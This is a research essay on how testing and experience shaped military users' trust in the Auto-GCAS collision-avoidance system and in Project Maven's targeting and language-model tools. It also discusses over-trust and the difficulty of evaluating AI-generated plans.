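*How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, a presentation by military researchers Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), reports "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to the idea. Pilots objected partly to giving up control at all. Air forces train fighter pilots to be self-reliant, and Koltai, Ho and colleagues found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. One saying was that such accidents weed out the weak. Several test pilots told these researchers that the system would help their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves.

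Pilots also worried that an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack, since fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. Earlier terrain warning systems had sounded so many needless warnings that pilots turned them off, according to Niedober and colleagues. A 2005–06 Pentagon study found that the rate of these ground collisions hadn't changed despite the addition of numerous ground warning systems.

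The warning systems are a clear example of disuse in service. But pilots resisted Auto-GCAS before they had seen it fail, so its developers had to build trust rather than preserve it.

### A margin of 1.5 seconds

The developers' requirements for Auto-GCAS, in order of priority, were to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. Ranking the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't save anyone while it is off.

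Testers ran test flights in 1997 to find out what pilots would count as a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Earlier researchers had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but this team used time.

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) says that pilots would accept a recovery if it was "timely and aggressive", a standard engineers still use. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A timely one starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when such a manoeuvre would still clear the ground. Pilots consider anything earlier a nuisance. The Arizona F-16 was losing at least 900 feet a second, so it would descend at least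 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. All the errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path had to fit within that margin.

The result also showed why warnings had failed. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, so a warning has to come at least two seconds before the last moment for recovery, which is early enough to be a nuisance. No improvement in the warning could fix this, so the tests led engineers to change the basic design and automate the recovery, which removed the delay caused by the pilot's reaction time.

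In a later test programme that ended in autumn 2010, the system carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. If those recoveries were typical of the ones pilots would need, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 560 would fail. They couldn't learn the rate of nuisance activations from this count, because measuring it takes long periods of ordinary flying, when the system should do nothing.

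### Interviews with engineers and test pilots

From 2012 to 2014, Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, led a study of how the people closest to the system had come to trust it. As part of this study, Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12. The engineers said they had withheld trust until test data showed that the system worked. When asked to graph their trust against the system's capability, they showed their trust moving closer over time to the level that capability warranted, but ending slightly below it.

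The researchers also asked how much automation the engineers would accept, on a ten-level scale that runs from the human doing nearly everything to the computer doing everything. 80% of the engineers and 65% of the test pilots chose level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The two groups agreed on the design's most contentious feature, though both had worked with it at length.

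Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, who had a median of two and a half years' experience with the system. The 11 who completed the graph mostly under-trusted it at first and, like the engineers, ended just short of full calibration. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pilots changed their minds mainly because the system avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, and its manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training. In an Air University article, *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons contrasts Auto-GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that used to interrupt people writing on their computers.

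The pilots' trust also depended on who built and recommended the system. Some trusted it before flying with it because they respected its engineers, and they said they would believe a fellow pilot's recommendation sooner than a manager's. Rumours damaged trust, including one that the system had failed to prevent a crash, when the aircraft hadn't carried it. Testing can't prevent a rumour like that, but published results and an accident report would help pilots to reject it.

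The interviews also showed a risk of over-trust. Three of the 15 pilots said the system would change how they flew, and one had already felt more comfortable flying lower because of it. Part of the concern was the display, where two arrowheads move towards each other and meet when the automatic recovery begins. The arrowheads help pilots anticipate the pull-up, but pilots could also use them to see how close to the ground they can fly. Pilots from developmental testing typically wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those from operational testing wanted them on.

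These interviews are better evidence of why test pilots trusted the system than of whether testing caused their trust. Koltai and colleagues warn that interviews can't establish cause, and that people who helped develop the system may have been biased in its favour. Several of the researchers also worked for organisations that had built or tested it.

### Trust in the squadrons

The Air Force fielded Auto-GCAS in September 2014. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analyses a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Pilots' use of the system was strongly related to how useful they thought it was, and perceived usefulness was moderately related to ease of use. Only about 12% of the pilots had experienced an activation when they answered, so most must have judged its usefulness from training, reputation or other pilots' accounts. Because the survey recorded opinions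 and use together, it can't show whether pilots used the system because they thought it useful or came to think it useful because they used it.

Researchers also began a four-year field study as the system spread through the fleet. Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, lists six bases the researchers planned to visit first, including ones in Alaska, Italy and South Korea, along with several Air National Guard bases. The researchers interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions had formed and changed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard about it and whether it affected their flying.

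*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the first year. Pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Its reliable performance, above all the lives it had saved, raised their trust. To the researchers' surprise, pilots said that activations hadn't harmed the system's reputation. The arrowheads seemed able to change how pilots flew, as some test pilots had feared.

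When the system had faults, pilots tended to blame the hardware, which helped preserve their trust. That trust was well calibrated if the hardware really was responsible. Their reaction also suggests that a failure in the field need not delay adoption by months when users already have reasons to trust a system and can see a limited cause. However, none of these faults killed anyone, and pilots might have reacted very differently if a needless pull-up had caused a crash.

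### Saves and new aircraft

By February 2015, within about five months of fielding, the Air Force had credited Auto-GCAS with saving its first F-16, over Syria. The Arizona student was the fourth pilot saved, and the Air Force released the cockpit video that September. AFRL counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved by July 2020. The latest count, from Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s.

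Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, but the survival of pilots who would almost certainly have died without it is strong evidence that it works. A full record would also include needless activations and crashes that the system didn't prevent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions, so even at its best it won't prevent them all.

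The saves also increased demand for the system. AFRL says the Air Force fielded it on the F-35 in 2019. Pressure from pilots had brought that version forward by about seven years, according to *Support* (2018), from the military news site StrategyPage. If so, pilots who had once resisted the system were now asking for it, and its success on one aircraft greatly shortened the wait on another. The US Navy plans to install it on two of its jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel will also fit it to its F-16s.

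In 2017 AFRL successfully flight-tested a version of the system that also prevents collisions between aircraft, but the data link used in the tests was unsuitable for service. At least three years later, the Air Force still couldn't field this version because AFRL was waiting for a link that aircraft could use to share their positions.

### Where the thirty years went

Niedober and colleagues give a detailed history, which makes it possible to separate testing from other causes of delay.

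| Period | Testing | Other causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | Flights on a research F-16, where the system was never the main project | Early versions worked in a limited range of flight conditions; money ran out in 1996 |
| 1997–2001 | Nuisance tests, tests of the full system, demonstrations | The team needed a foreign partner, Sweden, to continue |
| 2002–2007 | No major flight tests listed | Officials built a financial case and found new funding |
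| 2008–2010 | Final research and an extensive test programme | |
| 2011–2014 | Some testing likely during integration | Engineers fitted the system to production F-16s |

Dedicated test programmes therefore took up about eight of the 30 years. It would be badly wrong to say that Auto-GCAS spent three decades in testing.

Technical limits explain some of the early delay. According to Airman Magazine, the system was "fully functional" in the early 1990s, but engineers didn't test a version for the full range of flight until 1998. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, says data storage in the 1980s wasn't good enough to put the system on operational aircraft.

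The effects of money and distrust are harder to separate. Brill and colleagues blame distrust for the long delay, while Niedober and colleagues mostly describe a lack of funds. Both could be true. The test pilots said that combat systems often get money before safety systems, and Koltai and colleagues add in a revised version of their paper that older pilots, some of them now in administrative jobs, might be the slowest to trust Auto-GCAS. An official who believes that good pilots don't crash has little reason to fund a crash-prevention system, so distrust can delay adoption even if no operator refuses to use the system.

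Further tests didn't end the delay. In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accidents. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, then reviewed the data that had led the Air Force to halt the programme. The original study was unusable because it counted accidents without flying hours, so Mapes checked the accident reports and added the hours. He calculated that each dollar spent on Auto-GCAS would save $65 in replacement aircraft. According to NLR, the prospect of saving money finally convinced the Pentagon.

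### What the delay cost

In 2001 Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and Judson Brohmer, a photographer, died when their jet flew into the ground. The jet didn't have Auto-GCAS. The commander of George's old squadron later said the system could have saved them, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

The number of deaths due to late fielding is uncertain but can be roughly estimated. Suppose the Air Force had begun fitting the system right after the 2001 demonstrations and fielded it in 2004, ten years earlier than it did. Since 2014, Auto-GCAS has saved about one pilot and one F-16 a year. At that rate, the earlier start would have saved about ten more pilots and ten more aircraft. This estimate may be too low, because the Air Force needed time after 2014 to equip its fleet.

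*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a page on an F-16 enthusiasts' website, gives a higher figure. It says the Air Force had lost four or five aircraft a year to such crashes since the early 1990s, which would be 40 to 50 over ten years. But this figure isn't limited to F-16s and may include aircraft that couldn't have carried the system, so it is better treated as an upper limit.

Most of this loss came from the six years between the demonstrations and the final test programme, when funding and approval held the system up. The three years of final tests also delayed the system, and at one pilot a year that delay may have led to about three deaths. Some of that work might have been unnecessary if the Air Force had kept the programme going after 2001. The nuisance tests are much easier to defend. They took place within a single year, and without them pilots might have switched the system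 off, as they had done with the warnings. It would then have saved very few people, however early it arrived.

### Whether testing won the pilots over

The best evidence that testing mattered is the contrast between the automatic system and the warning systems. The same community of pilots, facing the same danger, rejected warning systems that interrupted them needlessly but accepted an automatic system whose designers had measured how much interruption they would tolerate. Test pilots also named the absence of false alarms as the main reason for their trust. But the automatic system also differs from the warning systems in acting without the pilot, and pilots might have accepted a well-designed automatic system after far fewer tests.

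Other explanations fit the record too. The first save came so soon after fielding that the field study can't separate the effect of years of testing from the effect of seeing the system save a colleague. Younger pilots, who grew up with automation, may also have been more willing to accept the system in 2014 than their predecessors would have been in 1994.

A comparison case would help to settle this. If another air force had fielded a similar system without the nuisance tests, researchers could see whether its pilots switched it off and for how long. A simulator study could come close by giving some pilots a version that pulls up 1.5 seconds before the last moment and others a version that pulls up three or four seconds before it. Without such a comparison, Auto-GCAS shows that long testing and wide acceptance can occur together, but not how much of the acceptance came from the testing.

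The case is also an imperfect guide to AI. Auto-GCAS uses no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. Its task is narrow, and a pilot can usually tell at once whether a pull-up was needed. Its developers could also spend years testing much the same design, which isn't possible with a language model that is replaced every few months.

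Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a system like Auto-GCAS, which monitors a human pilot, could instead monitor an AI and take over only when the AI was about to do something unsafe. Engineers would test the simple monitor thoroughly and wouldn't have to repeat that work each time the AI changed. This could make frequent updates much safer for a drone, because engineers can define in advance how close it may come to the ground or to another aircraft. The monitor would help far less with intelligence summaries, because nobody can write an equally simple rule for detecting a false sentence.

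## Maven and generative AI: wide use with limited prior testing

The strongest evidence against testing before fielding comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it from 2017 to 2021, deliberately used barely tested algorithms in real wars. According to Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026), an excerpt from her book on the programme, he argued that the only way to improve AI and teach people to trust it was to use it in combat before it was reliable. More than 100,000 people now use the software that grew out of the project.

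### The algorithm that analysts switched off

Before Maven, a team of analysts working around the clock could examine only a fraction of the video from a single drone, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in use by the end of that year. By December, American special operators in Somalia had algorithms that marked people and vehicles in drone footage. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, contrasts this rapid deployment with earlier military technologies that spent years in limited trials.

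*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson explains in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that the algorithm examined each frame of video separately. It might spot a vehicle in one frame but miss it in the next, so its marks flickered on and off. It also marked far too much. Analysts could see these mistakes and could still do the job by eye, so they had little reason to put up with the errors.

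The Maven team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them, in effect as free labour, and to encourage them to try the algorithms again. Together they adjusted the display, considering, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob that might hide a weapon. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had noticed. That success, together with the colleague's help, got the analysts out of the disuse trap, and even sceptics on Maven's own side began to change their minds.

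Officials gave a more positive account at the time. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, praised the team for refining the algorithm six times in about eight days, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the algorithm was about 80% accurate after a week of combat trials. But Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, even after operators had begun to find it useful.

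Both figures could be correct. Suppose some footage shows 100 vehicles, and the algorithm marks 80 of them along with 120 rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its marks are wrong. An official could honestly report the 80% figure, while an analyst would mostly notice the false marks.

The Somalia case supports the claim that users abandon a system that fails in front of them, but it doesn't justify a long delay for testing. Manson says the software remained "extremely shonky" for years, so waiting until it was reliable would have delayed its use by years. The analysts' refusal seems to have delayed the programme far less, because Maven had reached more than 60 sites by the end of 2018, although many potential users were still reluctant. A very short test might still have been worthwhile, because a few analysts watching the marks on ordinary drone footage would probably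 have complained about the flicker within a day.

The failure also did little harm. The team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less of a stir, and the analysts who disconnected the software lost nothing they had relied on. The result would be a poor guide to the effects of failure in an air defence system that could fire by itself.

### Testing every 90 days

Google, which had supplied some of the algorithms, let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. Cukor then turned to Palantir, which developed the Maven Smart System. It combines many sources of intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, suggests which weapons could reach them and sends strike requests up the chain of command.

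From 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024) describes the process in *Building the Tech Coalition*, based on interviews and watching one exercise. Developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release, which the corps timed to its exercises. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. A separate company ran continuous tests, and engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them the system and hear their complaints.

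Soldiers were doubtful at first, and one said of AI for artillery, "This s--- don't work." Probasco reports that experience overcame these doubts and that soldiers later became more selective. They noticed when a change in weather made an algorithm less accurate and asked the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen, while the corps kept using the system as a whole. This is close to calibrated trust, and it developed without a long test before fielding.

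Maven received little testing before its first use in Somalia, but the 18th Airborne Corps tested the Maven Smart System repeatedly with ordinary users before relying on it in a major war. The corps' experience is therefore a good argument for frequent operational tests rather than a single long test at the end of development. Many of Probasco's interviewees had helped to build or run the system, so they may have remembered the early doubts as easier to overcome than they were.

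The exercises measured the performance of both the corps and the software. Using the system, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. But in tests reported in 2024, Maven's algorithms alone correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the corps.

Using an algorithm that is worse than an analyst can still be sensible, because it can search images that nobody would otherwise have time to open, and an analyst can then check what it finds. To judge whether the corps was right to rely on Maven, testers would have to compare analysts who use the software with analysts who don't, and count how many of its errors the analysts fail to catch.

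In early 2022 American staff in Europe used Maven to find Russian forces and share their locations with Ukraine. Manson recalls in a podcast with Bateman that the algorithms did badly at first because developers hadn't adapted them to snow or tanks (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026). Staff gathered new satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight. According to Kraus, the corps was frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians by May, and it shared 267 on its busiest day. In this case engineers could fix a poor system before its users gave up on it, as Hegseth's strategy assumes.

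### More than 100,000 users

Maven spread fastest after its performance in Ukraine. A May 2024 contract was meant to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five major commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official said it was about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). On average, the number has doubled roughly every seven months since May 2025.

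Much of the latest growth came during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping them do this.

By late 2026 Maven was in routine military use. All the major American commands had it, and NATO had acquired its own version. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands and organisations in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Coast Guard included it in its modernisation plans in November, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) adds that it supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

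Generative AI, software that produces text or other new content, has spread partly through Maven. Staff can use the Smart System's language models to answer questions about documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections, and suggest courses of action. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and language models had raised it to 5,000. These are one official's estimates of capacity, and they don't show how many of the targets were correct.

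Access to language models is also growing outside Maven. GenAI.mil is meant to serve three million people, and in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. But these figures measure fielding, not adoption. Maven's total of 100,000 doesn't show how often people use the system or how many use its language models.

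Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a simple claim that troops adopt AI only after it has passed thorough tests. They fit better with the idea that troops adopt AI when it works well. Maven reached its first users in 2017 but became widespread only after 2022, when it worked much better. Supporters of testing could argue that it would have spread sooner if its first versions had been less annoying. But distrust wasn't the only obstacle in those years. *The Biggest Mistake the Pentagon Made in Early AI Adoption* attributes the slow start of military AI in general to incomplete records and old software that couldn't share data.

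### Why people use it

Maven's supporters would say that early use and fast fixes earned people's trust. The history of the 18th Airborne Corps supports this, but most of today's users came to Maven differently. At least 50,000 people became users between January and September 2026. Few of them can have had the corps' years of practice or seen the bad early versions, and many joined during a war, when demand for any targeting software would have risen.

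Orders may explain much of the recent growth in Maven's use. General Michael Kurilla told his staff at the 18th Airborne Corps in 2020 that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", and he used elements of Maven again after taking over Central Command, according to C4ISRNet. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Analysts whose old software is gone will also use Maven whether or not it deserves trust, and Stanley said in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

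Orders don't always keep a system in use, though. Work's personal backing didn't stop the operators in Somalia from disconnecting the algorithms. James Mazol, the official who announced the 100,000 users, said that "everybody wants this", and some commands probably do. But Mazol helps run the department promoting the system, and a command's enthusiasm doesn't show what its analysts think.

A more worrying possibility is that people use Maven readily because they don't see its mistakes. One officer described agreeing with its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In the targeting process Manson studied in 2023 and 2024, software had replaced people at three of the six points where they once took part and left them only supervising at a fourth, although a commander still made the final decision to strike. Patriot crews also came to trust automation too much. One wrong entry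 in a list of 1,000 targets is much harder to notice than the flickering marks in Somalia were.

Accepting targets quickly doesn't prove over-trust, since it may have been reasonable if the officer's targets had already gone through careful checks. Whether it was reasonable depends on how often the officer would have rejected a wrong target.

If users are missing serious errors, they may still lose trust later. Something similar happened with messaging apps in Ukraine. Kreps writes that soldiers chose to coordinate through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient, although they leaked information in ways users couldn't see. In September 2024, after soldiers had come to depend on Telegram, the government banned it on state-issued devices. A similar restriction on Maven would be far more disruptive now that it has replaced older systems.

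Usage totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but a few observations could.

| Main reason for use | If units could choose another tool | If testers planted errors in an exercise | After a serious error became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early use and fast fixes earned trust | Most would stay | Operators would catch most of them | Use would fall where the system failed and return after a fix |
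| Orders | Many would leave | Operators might catch them but would keep using the system | Use would depend on the next order |
| Users don't see its errors | Most would stay | Operators would accept many of them | Use would fall sharply, or commanders would restrict it |

Planting errors would be the most useful of these, because it distinguishes deserved trust from over-trust without waiting for a disaster. The Pentagon could do it in the exercises it already holds. Existing records could also help. People told Manson that the system tags its data so that investigators can trace each decision. If so, analysts could check how long operators spent on each target and how often they rejected a wrong one. The comparison should include people who joined in 2026 as well as the 18th Airborne Corps, since the newcomers are most likely to over-trust the system.

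### Plans that nobody can mark right or wrong

Maven's algorithms changed every few months but kept the same main task, so testers could run a new version on the same images and see whether it found more tanks. Language models change about as often, but people use the same model to summarise reports, draft orders and suggest how to fight a battle, so a good score on one task is weak evidence that the model will do the others well.

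Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The figures are out of date, but the wide range shows how much this rate can change when an office switches models.

The military may also replace a model for reasons unrelated to performance. Anthropic's model Claude powered Maven's language tools during the Iran campaign. In 2026, after the company refused to drop restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. What operators had learned about where they could trust Claude would not necessarily apply to its replacement.

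*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), an article from the US Army War College, describes a problem that would remain even if the models stopped changing. When software labels an enemy vehicle, someone can in principle check the label and retrain the software if it was wrong. But people may still disagree afterwards about the quality of a plan or an assessment of what an enemy intends, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on bad reasoning. Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't.

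Some forecasts are easier to test than this suggests. "The brigade will cross the river within 48 hours" turns out to be true or false, and testers can score a model on many such statements. But they would need about 350 forecasts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. At ten forecasts a week from each, that would take eight months, and under the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models, both would probably be out of date by then.

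Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check whether the forecast was right. If a commander destroys a bridge because a model predicted that a brigade would cross it, nobody finds out whether the brigade would have crossed. Plans nearly always have this problem, because a commander carries out one plan and never sees how the alternatives would have gone.

Pfaff would therefore judge "fit", meaning how well people and software work together in a particular setting. Commanders would ask whether the system presents the relevant information clearly, and whether staff use it to reach plausible explanations and revise them when new evidence arrives. They would repeat these questions in every decision cycle, so the assessment could keep up with changing models. But commanders and staff would be assessing a system that they may already trust too much, and a model that writes persuasively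 could make a weak explanation look plausible to all of them.

Even an excellent test result could do harm. Pfaff cites an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching for its failures. An officer who hears that a planning tool passed its tests might check its plans less carefully, even though the tests covered only the parts testers could score.

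Testers can still do useful work on those parts. They can check whether the units, distances and fuel supplies in a plan match reality. They can also run exercises in which the organisers know what the simulated enemy intends, and see whether staff notice when a plan depends on a false fact. Good results would justify trusting the model's facts and, to some extent, its users' ability to check them, but would not show that its plans were good.

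This makes users less likely to reject a language model for bad advice in the way that analysts in Somalia rejected Maven. Those analysts could see the marks flicker, whereas officers whose plan fails can blame the enemy, the weather or bad luck. They could therefore spend years using a model that plans badly.
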